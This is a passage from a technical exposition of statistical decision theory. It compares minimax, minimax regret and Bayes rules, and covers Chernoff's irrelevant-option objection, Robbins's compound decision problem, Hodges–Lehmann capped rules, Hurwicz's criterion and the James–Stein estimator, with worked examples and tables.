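In the limit, slightly less than half the weight is on signals with π about 0.8/√n above ½. The number of signals pointing to the true state then exceeds n/2 by about 0.8√n on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.5√n. The excess is big enough to matter but too small to distinguish reliably from chance. However large n is, Nature can keep it that way by picking a π closer to ½, so the largest regret stays above zero even with unlimited data. If π could take only finitely many values, they could be told apart with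 a large enough sample.

The decision-maker still learns the state eventually for any fixed π above ½. The decision-maker's squared error falls roughly as exp(−C√n), where C is about 3.2·(2π − 1), while an oracle's falls at least as fast as exp(−Dn) for some constant D that depends on π. Quadrupling the number of signals therefore doubles the exponent for the decision-maker but quadruples it for the oracle. Che and colleagues call this difference the price of robustness. It arises because the decision-maker always allows for the signals being close to noise, and in large samples gives them too little weight.

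### When minimax regret ignores useful data

Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy claim that their strategy ignores the learning sample only if some strategy without data already matches the oracle at every θ. Their argument uses a version of the theorem on ignored data. Suppose a strategy that uses no data has the smallest possible regret at θ*, and its regret is no larger at any other θ. The smallest possible regret at θ* is zero, since an oracle's rule for θ* attains it. The strategy's regret is therefore zero at every θ, and using data cannot reduce it.

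So a single value of θ cannot make a minimax regret decision-maker ignore useful data, as θ = 0.5 does to a minimax decision-maker in the running example. But the theorem does not cover cases where Nature spreads its weights over several values. For example, in the running example without a label, an informant might report only whether θ lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The report is the same for θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.95, so the largest regret is 0.118 with or without it. Ignoring the report is therefore a minimax regret strategy, although using it could lower the risk at θ = 0.65 from 0.159 to 0.148.

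In this case, a better minimax regret strategy does use the report. The failure can be more serious when Θ is infinite. In the policy problem with a noisy estimate of the effect, minimax regret leads to doing nothing.

Minimax regret fails in a different way when the decision-maker cares about a quantile of the outcome, such as the median, instead of its average. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, consider a choice between two treatments with outcomes from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The decision-maker has a finite sample of outcomes for each treatment. Regret is the quantile under the better treatment minus the quantile under the rule. They prove that, for every quantile strictly between the lowest and the highest, every rule has a maximum regret of 1, the largest possible value. Every rule is therefore a minimax regret rule,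 including those that ignore the sample.

The reason is that a quantile can jump. Suppose treatment A succeeds slightly more than half the time and treatment B never does. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the median outcome under A is 1. A doctor who goes by the data will sometimes choose B after an unlucky sample. If A's success rate is close enough to one half, these few mistakes bring the overall success rate below one half, and the median falls to 0. The regret is then 1, even though the average outcome has hardly changed. Guggenberger and colleagues show how to construct such a pair of treatments for every rule.

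In a second version, the decision-maker knows the relevant quantile of the old treatment and has data only on the new one. If the known quantile is above one half, never using the new treatment is the only minimax regret rule. If it is below one half, always using the new treatment is a minimax regret rule. If it is exactly one half, every rule is a minimax regret rule.

Rules that are equally good by this criterion can perform very differently. Guggenberger and colleagues simulated samples of 30 outcomes of the new treatment under 18,564 possible distributions. In one set of simulations, treatments were judged by the 10 percent quantile of their outcomes. This quantile was known to be one half for the old treatment, which made every rule optimal by the minimax regret criterion. The average regret over the distributions was as follows.

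| Rule | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Never use the new treatment | 0 |
| Always use it | 0.35 |
| Toss a coin | 0.36 |
| Use it if its sample quantile is higher | 0.43 |

The last figure depends heavily on the distribution of the old treatment's outcomes. With a different distribution that had the same known quantile, the rule that follows the sample had an average regret of only 0.06.

These results are consistent with the theorems of Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy, which concern expected losses. Expected loss is linear in the decision probabilities, so a rule that rarely makes a mistake has little regret, but a quantile lacks this property. Jörg Stoye proved in 2009 that when the goal is the average outcome and the two samples are matched pairs of successes and failures, the minimax regret rule is to choose the treatment with more successes. Guggenberger and colleagues suggest using a minimax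 regret rule for the average even when the goal is a quantile, because it is also one of the optimal rules for the quantile.

### Options that nobody chooses

Another objection, which also applies to expected losses, is that adding an option can reverse a minimax regret choice between two others, even if nobody chooses the new one. The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed this out in 1954. In this example, θ has two possible values, and the table gives the loss of each option.

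| Option | Loss at θ₁ | Loss at θ₂ | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret, with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 8 | – | 8 |

When only A and B are available, the lowest losses are 2 at θ₁ and 0 at θ₂, and A's largest regret is smaller than B's. Adding option C lowers the best loss at θ₁ to 0. This raises the regret of both A and B there by 2, and B's largest regret is now the smallest of the three. Adding C also shifts the choice toward B when randomizing is allowed. With only A and B, the minimax regret strategy chooses A with probability 0.6. With C available, it chooses A with probability 0.2, even though it never chooses C.

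This looks irrational, since C provides no information about θ or the losses of A and B. Minimax applied to the losses themselves does not have this problem. It favours B in both cases because B's largest loss is 3, while A's is 4.

A defender of minimax regret can reply that regret measures missed opportunities, and C creates a new one. Adding C raises the most that choosing A can forgo from 2 to 4. The reply is consistent, but a decision-maker has reason to accept it only if they care about what was attainable as well as the losses that actually occur. The objection is weaker in the running example, because the options are all the possible ways of using x and the label, and that set is fixed from the start.

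One can also avoid the reversal by choosing a fixed benchmark. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy point out that minimax regret is one member of a family of criteria that minimise

max [R(δ, θ) − α(θ)] / β(θ), with the maximum over all θ in Θ,

for chosen numbers α(θ) and β(θ) > 0. Minimax has α = 0 and β = 1, and minimax regret has α(θ) = r(θ) and β = 1. But α(θ) could also be the risk of an existing system that the designer hopes to beat, or a target set by the application. If these numbers stay the same when a new option appears, an option that nobody chooses cannot change the choice between the others.

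Being able to choose the benchmark makes the criterion less definite. For example, setting α = 0 and β(θ) = r(θ) compares risks with the oracle's by ratio instead of by difference, which Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy regard as no less reasonable. In the running example, this raises c from 0.60 to about 1.03. The risk is then never more than 1.68 times the oracle's, whereas the rule with c = 0.60 has about twice the oracle's risk at θ = 0.95. But the largest difference from the oracle's risk rises from 0.042 to 0.108. Using ratios gives more weight to values of θ where the oracle's risk is small, and the theory does not determine whether those values should get more weight.

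### Computing the rule in larger problems

Exact minimax regret rules are known for only a few problems. In one, a doctor must choose between two treatments but has data on only one of them. Guggenberger and Huang prove that choosing the observed treatment with probability equal to its share of successes is a minimax regret rule. If the observed treatment worked in 7 of 10 patients, the doctor uses it with probability 0.7. Under the least favourable prior, the observed treatment has a success rate of one half, and the other treatment either always works or never does.

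In most problems, one has to approximate the rule, which is hard because there are so many strategies. With 300 observations on each of two treatments, about 10¹³⁶³⁷ deterministic rules remain even after symmetry excludes many others, too many for any computer to evaluate one by one.

Guggenberger and Huang use *fictitious play*, in which the statistician and Nature take turns, each choosing a best reply to the average of the other's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this method converges for zero-sum games.

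1. Nature searches a grid of success rates for the pair at which the statistician's current rule has the most regret.
2. The computer adds this pair to Nature's past choices, which together act as a prior.
3. The statistician finds the Bayes strategy for this prior. For each possible sample, this means choosing the treatment with the higher expected success rate.
4. The computer mixes this strategy into the statistician's current rule, and the next round begins.

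The third step avoids the huge list of rules because it deals with each possible sample separately. As in the method of Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy, each round gives an upper and a lower bound on the smallest worst-case regret, at least for the success rates on the grid. Robinson's version gives every past choice equal weight, but Guggenberger and Huang found that the method converged faster when recent choices got more weight.

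With five observations per treatment, the starting rule chooses the treatment with more successes. In a tie, it favours treatment 2 if more than half of all observations were successes and treatment 1 if fewer were. Its largest regret is 0.0703. After 150 rounds, the largest regret was 0.0543, which matches the known minimum to four decimals. The exact minimax regret rule differs from the starting rule only by tossing a coin in a tie, so the whole improvement comes from handling ties differently.

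With 300 observations per treatment, 2,000 rounds took 51 minutes on a desktop computer and gave a largest regret of 0.006939 on the grid. The exact minimum over all success rates is 0.006940.

The method also works for outcomes anywhere between 0 and 1. The statistician replaces each outcome y with a random success or failure, where success has probability y, and then applies the rule for successes and failures. This preserves the minimax regret property, although it discards some information in the sample.

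Guggenberger and Huang give no general limit on the number of rounds, and fictitious play is slow in some games. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues have a method that finds a rule within ε of the minimum in a number of rounds at most proportional to ln(f)/ε², where f is the number of deterministic rules. Even for the 10¹³⁶³⁷ rules above, ln(f) is only about 31,400. But this limit does not include the computation within each round, which can be substantial when there are so many rules.

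The slowest part of Guggenberger and Huang's computation is Nature's search. A grid with 1,000 steps for each success rate has about a million points for two treatments and about a billion for three.

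## Worst-case guarantees against average performance

Minimax and minimax regret both judge a strategy by the highest point of a curve. Someone who cares about the rest of the curve can average the risk instead. The *average risk* of a strategy δ is

r(τ, δ) = Σ τ(θ) · R(δ, θ),

as in Wald's game, except that the decision-maker now chooses the weights τ(θ) instead of Nature.

Averaging a strategy's risk over the possible values of θ requires weights. People often use equal weights without comment, as Guggenberger and colleagues did in their simulations. But equal weights are still a choice, and they depend on the scale used for the parameter, as Fisher complained. The weights don't have to be probabilities. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) describes them as the relative importance of the possible states of nature. It also points out that a strategy's average risk under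 the worst possible weights equals its maximum risk, because all the weight can be put on the θ where the risk is highest.

### Estimating a success rate

Estimating a success rate shows the trade-off in exact formulas. Suppose X of n patients recover on a treatment with an unknown recovery rate θ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The decision-maker announces an estimate a and incurs a loss of (a − θ)². An oracle would announce θ and incur no loss, so risk and regret are the same here.

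The maximum likelihood estimate is X/n. It is right on average, so its risk is just its variance:

θ(1 − θ)/n.

This is zero at θ = 0 and θ = 1 and reaches its maximum of 1/(4n) at θ = ½.

*Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1950) gives explicit minimax estimates for several problems with squared error. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) derives one of them, the estimate for a success rate, by looking for a Bayes strategy with constant risk.

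1. Take weights proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, with a and b both positive. The Bayes estimate is then (X + a)/(n + a + b). This is the share of recoveries after adding a imaginary recoveries and b imaginary failures to the data.
2. The risk of this estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, which comes to [nθ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)²] / (n + a + b)².
3. Collect the powers of θ in the numerator. It becomes a² + [n − 2a(a + b)]θ + [(a + b)² − n]θ².
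4. Both brackets are zero when a + b = √n and a = b = √n/2. Only a² is left, which equals n/4.

The estimate is therefore (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), and its risk at every θ is

(n/4)/(n + √n)² = 1/(4(1 + √n)²).

The minimax strategy here is a Bayes strategy with constant risk, and any such strategy is minimax. With 70 recoveries among 100 patients, the maximum likelihood estimate is 0.70 and the minimax estimate is 75/110, or about 0.68.

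| | n = 4 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest risk, maximum likelihood | 0.0625 | 0.00250 |
| Largest risk, minimax | 0.0278 | 0.00207 |
| Average risk with equal weights, maximum likelihood | 0.0417 | 0.00167 |
| Average risk with equal weights, minimax | 0.0278 | 0.00207 |
| Values of θ where minimax has lower risk | 0.13 to 0.87 | 0.29 to 0.71 |

Neither estimate dominates the other at any sample size, since maximum likelihood has the lower risk when the parameter is near 0 or 1 and minimax has the lower risk when it is near ½. At n = 4, minimax has both the lower average risk and the lower maximum risk. At n = 100, minimax still has the lower maximum, but maximum likelihood has the lower average. Maximum likelihood first has the lower average at n = 20.

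Minimax does so well at n = 4 because √n/2 is then 1, which makes the minimax estimate (X + 1)/6 also the Bayes strategy for equal weights. It therefore minimizes both the maximum expected loss and the equal-weight average.

Minimax becomes less attractive as n grows. Hoff notes that the range of parameter values where it has lower risk shrinks. At n = 10,000, that range runs only from 0.43 to 0.57. The largest risk of maximum likelihood is 2 percent above that of minimax, while the average risk of minimax is 47 percent above that of maximum likelihood.

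At n = 100, the Bayes estimate for equal weights, (X + 1)/102, has an average risk of 0.00163 and a largest risk of 0.00240, both slightly lower than for maximum likelihood. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (2026) also identifies Bayes estimates of this form with a smaller largest risk than maximum likelihood. But (X + 1)/102 doesn't dominate the maximum likelihood estimate, X/n, because X/n is never wrong when θ = 0.

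All these comparisons assume squared error. If the loss is instead (a − θ)²/[θ(1 − θ)], an error of a given size counts more when θ is near 0 or 1. Maximum likelihood then has a risk of 1/n at every θ, and Hoff shows that it is minimax. Every estimate with a fixed number of imaginary recoveries and failures has an infinite worst-case risk, because θ(1 − θ) vanishes as θ approaches 0 or 1 but the estimate's bias does not. Maximum likelihood is therefore better by the minimax criterion, although *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* concludes that no meaningful minimax comparison between it and these estimates is possible.

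### Five rules for one label

In the running example, equal weights on all values of θ from 0.05 to 0.95 make the average of q, the probability that the label matches the current state, 0.635. The average risk of the rule with trust c is therefore

0.635·Φ(−1 − c) + 0.365·Φ(c − 1).

| Rule | c | Largest risk | Largest regret | Average risk, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0 | 0.159 | 0.118 | 0.159 |
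| Bayes for equal weights | 0.28 | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.150 |
| Minimax regret | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.042 | 0.161 |
| Rule that dominates maximum likelihood | 1.13 | 0.284 | 0.125 | 0.212 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.47 | 0.344 | 0.186 | 0.253 |

Each of the first three rules is best in one column, and maximum likelihood is worst in all three. But for the success rate at n = 100, maximum likelihood had a lower average than minimax, mainly because there was more data. With ten labels instead of one, maximum likelihood's average risk falls to about 0.134, well below minimax's 0.159, although its largest risk, 0.173, is still higher.

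An oracle's risk would average 0.122 with these weights. The best use of one label lowers the average from 0.159 to 0.150, only about a quarter of the way to the oracle's average. The minimax regret rule has a slightly higher average than ignoring the label, because it relies on the label more than equal weights justify.

Other weights give a different ranking. With half the weight on θ = 0.05 and half on θ = 0.95, the averages for the five rules, in the order of the table, are 0.159, 0.114, 0.082, 0.067 and 0.071. Maximum likelihood is now second best and minimax is last. With all the weight on θ = 0.5, the rules rank in the same order as they do by largest risk.

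### Many objects at once

The drawback of a strict guarantee is easiest to see in a problem that Robbins published in 1951. Suppose a laboratory receives n blood tests from one clinic in a single batch, without confirmed diagnoses, and has to classify every patient. The loss is the share of patients classified wrongly. The patients' results are independent, so treating each one separately seems natural.

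In Robbins's special case of the theorem on ignored data, which Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy restate, the minimax risk stays at 0.159 however large the batch is.

Robbins proposed using the whole batch to choose the threshold. Putting his shortcut estimate of θ, (1 + x̄)/2, where x̄ is the average signal, into the oracle's threshold gives the rule: guess state 1 for every object with

xᵢ > ½·ln((1 − x̄)/(1 + x̄)).

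The rule assigns every object to state 1 if x̄ is 1 or more, and to state 2 if x̄ is −1 or less. With a batch of one, it classifies the object by the sign of x.

With 100 objects, the risk of Robbins's rule is roughly 0.161 at θ = 0.5, 0.130 at θ = 0.75 and 0.045 at θ = 0.95. The minimax risk is 0.159 at all three. Compared with the minimax rule, Robbins's rule therefore leads the laboratory to make about two more errors per thousand decisions at θ = 0.5 and more than a hundred fewer at θ = 0.95. With 1,000 objects, the extra errors at θ = 0.5 fall to about two in ten thousand, and the risk at θ = 0.95 is 0.041, almost as low as it would be if θ were known.

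*Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions* describes the risk of Robbins's rule as uniformly close to the envelope risk function for sufficiently large n. It also extends the idea from two normal distributions to any two known distributions. For a large batch, the rule therefore has a lower average risk than minimax unless the weights are concentrated very near θ = 0.5.

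Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy object that Robbins's example does not specify what requirement the rule must satisfy, except that the requirement cannot be minimax. Without a stated requirement, it is hard to know what the equivalent rule would be in another problem. They propose minimising the largest regret over the batch. Another option is to minimise average risk, which has the advantage that a large batch provides information about the weights when its objects have different parameter values.

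Later work uses batches in this way to estimate many quantities together. *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (2025) estimates a separate success rate for each of many groups. Each estimate is the pooled success rate of all the groups, plus a fraction of the difference between the group's own rate and the pooled rate, plus a correction based on a separate prediction for the group. The paper also bounds the method's regret.

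### A cap on the worst case

Robbins's rule slightly weakens the guarantee without setting a limit in advance. In 1952 Hodges and Lehmann proposed a compromise that sets one. The decision-maker chooses weights τ and a cap C, then minimises the average risk r(τ, δ) among strategies whose risk is at most C at every θ. If C equals the minimax risk, only minimax strategies qualify. If C is at least the largest risk of the Bayes strategy for τ, the cap has no effect.

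The solution is itself a Bayes strategy, but for different weights. Suppose someone believes in τ only to the extent 1 − ε and thinks that with probability ε any other weights η might apply. Let δ* be the Bayes strategy for the mixture (1 − ε)τ + εη, where η gives weight only to values of θ at which the risk of δ* reaches its maximum C. Then for any strategy δ,

(1 − ε)·r(τ, δ) + ε·r(η, δ) ≥ (1 − ε)·r(τ, δ*) + ε·C.

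If δ also stays within the cap, r(η, δ) is at most C, so r(τ, δ) is at least r(τ, δ*). Therefore, no strategy within the cap has a lower average risk than δ*.

With equal weights for τ, ε = ½ and all of η on θ = 0.5, the running example gives an average of 0.284 for θ² and 0.216 for θ(1 − θ) after label 1, so c ≈ 0.14. The largest risk of this rule is 0.161, at θ = 0.5, and its average risk is 0.152. Compared with ignoring the label, the rule achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction in average risk, with about a quarter of the increase in the largest risk that the full reduction would bring. The first small departure from minimax reduces the average risk most for a given increase in the largest risk, because near c = 0 the average falls in proportion to c while the largest risk rises in proportion to c².

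These rules were hard to compute for a long time. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, quote an earlier description of them as "extremely messy and difficult to work with", and show that modern convex optimisation can find them efficiently. They consider a batch of normal observations, each with variance 1 and its own unknown mean, and score the estimates by squared error. The maximum likelihood strategy estimates each mean by its observation. This strategy is also minimax, and its risk, or expected squared error, is 1 whatever the true means are.

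Suppose the means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The Bayes estimate is then x/2, which has an average risk of 0.50. But its risk at a mean of θ is ¼ + θ²/4, which has no upper limit and is 6.5 at θ = 5.

- If x is between about −1.98 and 1.98, use x/2 as before.
- Otherwise move x towards zero by 0.99 and no further.

An observation of 5 thus becomes 4.01 instead of 2.5. The largest risk of this rule is about 1.98. In the simulations of Koenker and Gu, both the approximation and the exact capped rule had an average error of 0.53. Limiting the worst case to about twice that of minimax, instead of leaving it unlimited, therefore raised the average error by 0.03. With ε = 0.4, the average error was about 0.69, well below 1.

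They also used Robbins's approach to estimate the distribution of the means from the batch itself before applying the cap. With 100 observations and ε = 0.05, the exact rule had an average error of 0.57 with or without the cap, because the error in estimating the distribution affected the result more than the cap did. With 1,000 observations, the average error was 0.51 without the cap and 0.53 with it.

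These simulations drew the means from distributions that suited the initial weights, so they measure how much the cap worsens performance when it is unnecessary. The cap helps only when some means are far from the values implied by the weights.

### Weighting the best and worst cases

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that needs no weights on the individual values of θ. The decision-maker looks only at the best and worst outcomes of each option and takes a weighted average of the two. Hurwicz stated the criterion for utilities. For risks, it means minimising

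w · min R(δ, θ) + (1 − w) · max R(δ, θ),

with the minimum and maximum over Θ and a weight w between 0 and 1. With w = 0 this is minimax. With w = 1 the decision-maker considers only the most favourable θ.

Hurwicz also gave a reason for ignoring everything between the extremes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents a simplified version of his theorem with four conditions:

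- Preferences are consistent, in the sense that anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as desirable, and one that is better in every state is preferred.
- Swapping the outcomes of two states makes no difference.
- Merging two states makes no difference when neither of the options under comparison distinguishes between them.

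The last two express complete ignorance because they rule out treating one state as more probable than another, or a larger number of states as more probable than a smaller number. With three states, for example, we can write an option's losses in order, such as (1, 1, 9).

1. Compare (1, 1, 9) with (9, 9, 1). Neither distinguishes the first two states, so one can merge them. The options become (1, 9) and (9, 1), which are equally good because they differ only by a swap.
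2. Since (9, 9, 1) is equivalent to (1, 9, 9) by another swap, (1, 1, 9) and (1, 9, 9) are equally good.
3. Any option (1, m, 9) with m between 1 and 9 lies between these two, so it is equally good as well.

*An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 2011) offers a possible characterisation of complete ignorance in which only the best and worst losses matter.

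The conclusion is hard to accept because (1, 1, 9) is never worse than (1, 9, 9) and is much better in the middle state. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* calls the focus on extremes too restrictive. It also shows that the four conditions contradict each other if the second is strengthened slightly to require preferring an option that is never worse than another and is better in at least one state. A reader's comment on the post attributes the difficulty to the refusal to assign probabilities, which leaves no principled way to weight the middle cases.

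A different problem appears in the running example with w = ½, where a lopsided strategy has a better score than the best rule in the one-parameter family. That rule has c ≈ 0.43. Its lowest risk is 0.096 and its highest is 0.180, for a score of 0.138. The lopsided strategy sets the threshold at −0.65 after label 1 and 0.13 after label 2. Its lowest risk is 0.071, at θ = 0.95, and its highest is 0.188, for a score of 0.130. Its risk at θ = 0.05 is 0.143, which does not affect the score.

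The mirror image of this strategy, which favours θ = 0.05, has the same score. A doctor who follows Hurwicz's criterion therefore has to favour one end of the range without any reason to prefer it. Tossing a coin between the two strategies would remove the bias, but it would make the score worse by raising the lowest risk. As w approaches 1, the doctor ends up assuming that θ = 0.95 whatever the label, with a risk of 0.648 if θ is really 0.05.

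### Choosing the cap and the weights

Both compromises have settings that someone must choose. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy leave the choice among Bayes strategies to the requirements of the application, and Koenker and Gu call the choice of tuning parameters "a delicate issue". A cap is easier for a non-statistician to choose because it is a number of errors. A clinic can say that it will accept at most 17 wrong diagnoses per hundred. Hurwicz's w and the ε of the previous compromise have no such direct meaning.

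In the running example, no rule can meet a cap on risk below 0.159, and with equal weights a cap above 0.168 has no effect. Capping risk can still leave large regret. The rule that keeps risk below 0.161 has a risk of 0.134 at θ = 0.95, more than three times an oracle's. If a clinic instead caps regret at 0.05 and minimises the same average, the rule has c ≈ 0.49, with an average risk of 0.155 and a largest risk of 0.187.

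The weights have a factual meaning when many clinics use the same rule. If τ(θ) is the share of all patients who attend clinics with disease rate θ, the average risk is the whole system's error rate. Records from the clinics can supply these weights. A health authority responsible for the system has good reason to minimise that average.

But a low average risk elsewhere does not help patients at an unusual clinic. Koenker and Gu warn that methods of this kind may do well overall and yet "fail spectacularly for some subpopulations or individuals". This is a reason to give the people who would bear the largest risk, or their representative, a say in the cap, even if the authority chooses the weights.

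With a single clinic and a fixed θ, there may be no population from which to take weights. The weights then express an opinion about θ, a judgment of how much errors matter at each value, or a mixture of the two. The average can't separate these because it depends only on the product of the weight and the loss. Doubling the weight on a value of θ therefore has the same effect on the choice of strategy as doubling every loss there. A statistician can estimate how common each value of θ is, but it is up to the clinic and its patients to judge how much an error matters at each one.

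## Where maximum likelihood and minimax agree: normal means and large samples

In the running example, maximum likelihood relies too heavily on one label, while minimax ignores the labels no matter how many there are. In other problems the two strategies lead to the same action. The simplest such problem has one measurement x from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ, which can be any real number. The decision-maker chooses an estimate a of θ, and the loss is (a − θ)², so risk and regret are the same, as they were for the success rate.

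### One normal mean

The density of x is highest when θ = x, so the maximum likelihood estimate is x. Its risk is the variance of the measurement, which is 1 at every θ. With n measurements, the estimate is the sample mean, whose variance is 1/n. In units of 1/√n, this is the same problem as with one measurement.

The estimate x is also minimax. The equal-risk test does not apply directly, because x is not a Bayes estimate for any prior, but we can prove the result using a sequence of increasingly wide priors.

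1. Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance A. The Bayes estimate is then x·A/(1 + A).
2. The average risk of this estimate is A/(1 + A), and no other estimate has a lower average under the same prior.
3. The largest risk of any strategy is at least its average risk, so it is at least A/(1 + A).
4. This holds for every A. With A = 99 the bound is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as A grows, so no strategy can keep its risk below a limit smaller than 1.

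In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, James and Stein credit Girshick and Savage with proving the minimax property for a wider class of problems. Wald tried to prove in 1939 that such estimates are admissible, but James and Stein found his argument unconvincing because it changes the order of two integrals without justification.

For a single normal mean, x is admissible, which makes it the only minimax estimate. Any other minimax estimate would have a risk of at most 1 everywhere, and because x is admissible, that risk would have to be exactly 1 everywhere. But averaging two different estimates with equal risk always lowers the expected squared error, so the average of x and the other estimate would dominate x, contradicting its admissibility.

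The agreement depends on θ being unrestricted. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1. The maximum likelihood estimate is x, moved to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside. Its risk is highest at θ = 0, where it is 0.516. The minimax estimate is tanh x, the Bayes estimate for a prior with half its weight on −1 and half on 1. Its risk is 0.394 at θ = 0 and rises to 0.450 at the ends. The maximum likelihood estimate's risk is never below 0.454, so the minimax estimate strictly dominates it.

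### Three or more means

Suppose there are d measurements, x₁ to x_d, each with variance 1 and its own unknown mean, and the loss is the sum of the d squared errors. Maximum likelihood again estimates each mean by its measurement, with a total risk of d. This strategy is still minimax, by the same argument with wide priors, with dA/(1 + A) in place of A/(1 + A).

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, discovered that it is nevertheless inadmissible when d is 3 or more. James and Stein later gave an explicit estimate that beats it:

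(1 − (d − 2)/‖x‖²) · x, where ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x_d².

This moves every measurement towards zero by the same proportion. The expected value of ‖X‖² is ‖θ‖² + d, so the measurements taken together are on average further from zero than the means are, which is a reason to move them closer.

James and Stein calculated the risk by way of the Poisson distribution. Integration by parts gives a shorter derivation.

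1. Take the estimate x − b·x/‖x‖² for any constant b. Its squared error is ‖X − θ‖² − 2b·Σ(Xᵢ − θᵢ)Xᵢ/‖X‖² + b²/‖X‖².
2. The first term has the expected value d. For the second, use the fact that E[(Xᵢ − θᵢ)·g(X)] equals E[∂g/∂xᵢ]. This is integration by parts, since (x − θ)·φ(x − θ) is minus the derivative of φ(x − θ).
3. Here g is xᵢ/‖x‖², whose derivative with respect to xᵢ is 1/‖x‖² − 2xᵢ²/‖x‖⁴. Adding these up over all d measurements gives (d − 2)/‖x‖².
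4. The risk is therefore d − [2b(d − 2) − b²]·E[1/‖X‖²]. The bracket is largest at b = d − 2, where it equals (d − 2)².

The James–Stein risk is thus

d − (d − 2)²·E[1/‖X‖²].

When d is at least 3, the expected value is finite and positive, so the risk is below d at every θ. When d = 2, the sum in step 3 is zero and no value of b lowers the risk. James and Stein confirm that the usual estimate is admissible for two means as well as for one.

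If all the means are zero, ‖X‖² has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so E[1/‖X‖²] = 1/(d − 2) and the risk is exactly 2, however many means there are. For other values of θ, the risk follows from James and Stein's result that E[1/‖X‖²] = E[1/(d − 2 + 2K)], where K is a Poisson variable with mean ‖θ‖²/2.

| Number of means | Maximum likelihood | James–Stein, all means 0 | James–Stein, average squared mean 1 | James–Stein, average squared mean 10 |
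|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.59 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 6.21 | 9.40 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 51.2 | 91.2 |

The improvement is large when there are many means, not far from zero. For large d, the risk per mean approaches c/(1 + c), where c is the average squared mean. This is also the average risk of the Bayes estimate for a normal prior with variance c. The James–Stein estimate does almost as well without a prior because (d − 2)/‖x‖² estimates 1/(1 + c), the proportion by which the Bayes estimate shrinks each measurement. Robbins's rule for a batch of blood tests uses the whole batch in a similar way.

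The James–Stein estimate is itself inadmissible, because replacing the factor in front of x with zero whenever it is negative lowers the risk at every θ. The factor is negative when ‖x‖² is less than d − 2, and it then reverses the sign of every measurement. With ten means that are all zero, this happens 37 percent of the time.

James and Stein gave an example with a loss that may be bounded, in reply to some early readers who suspected that the result depended on squared error having no upper limit. The loss in the example is a concave function of the total squared error. An estimate that shrinks x less, (1 − b/(a + ‖x‖²))·x with b small and a large, still has lower risk than x whatever the true means are. They also state that the measurements need not be normal if their errors have finite fourth moments.

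### Why the proof for finite Θ fails here

The maximum likelihood estimate of three or more normal means is minimax, but another strategy strictly dominates it. A minimax strategy cannot be strictly dominated when Θ is finite, because the dominating strategy would have its largest risk at some θ′, and the dominated strategy would have a higher risk there, so it would not be minimax.

No such θ′ exists for the James–Stein estimate. Its risk rises towards d as ‖θ‖ increases, but never reaches it. Maximum likelihood has strictly higher risk at every θ, but the upper limit of the risk over all θ is d for both strategies, so both are minimax.

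The improvement also has no positive minimum, because it is roughly (d − 2)²/‖θ‖² when ‖θ‖ is large. In a finite problem, by contrast, for any dominated strategy there is always another strategy that improves on it by at least some fixed positive amount at every θ.

If the decision-maker knows that ‖θ‖ is at most some number m, the proof works again. The James–Stein risk then reaches its maximum at ‖θ‖ = m, where it is below d. Maximum likelihood that ignores the bound is therefore no longer minimax, however large m is, although the difference in maximum risk may be tiny.

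### Whose errors count

The usual objection to the James–Stein estimate is that it lowers the total expected squared error while making some individual estimates worse. Suppose nine of ten means are zero and the tenth is √10, or about 3.16. The expected squared errors are as follows.

| | Maximum likelihood | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of 3.16 | 1 | 2.88 |
| Each mean of zero | 1 | 0.37 |
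| Total | 10 | 6.21 |

The total falls by more than a third, but the error for the unusual mean nearly triples. If each mean is the average response to a drug at a different hospital, the tenth hospital has good reason to object to the larger error, and may also question why measurements from nine unrelated hospitals should affect its estimate at all.

The stated loss was the total squared error across all the hospitals. A health service that cares equally about squared errors at every hospital, and can accept a larger error at one in return for smaller errors elsewhere, should prefer the James–Stein estimate. Someone who cares only about the tenth hospital has a different loss, for which x₁₀ remains minimax and admissible, so Stein's result doesn't give that person a better estimate.

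One way to reduce the harm is to shrink the measurements towards their common average instead of zero. Beran (1995) gives this extension of the method in *The Role of Hajek's Convolution Theorem in Statistical Theory*. It dominates maximum likelihood for four or more means and improves on it most when the means are similar. Another way is to limit how far any measurement can move, as in the capped rules of Hodges and Lehmann, but a cap limits the damage to an unusual hospital without removing it.

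### Large samples

With a large sample, many estimation problems resemble estimating one normal mean when we consider only parameter values within a distance of order 1/√n of some θ₀. Larger differences become obvious as the sample grows, and much smaller ones have no detectable effect on the data.

Write the true value as θ₀ + h/√n, where h is now the unknown quantity. In a smooth model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between this value and θ₀ is approximately

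h·Δ − ½h²·I,

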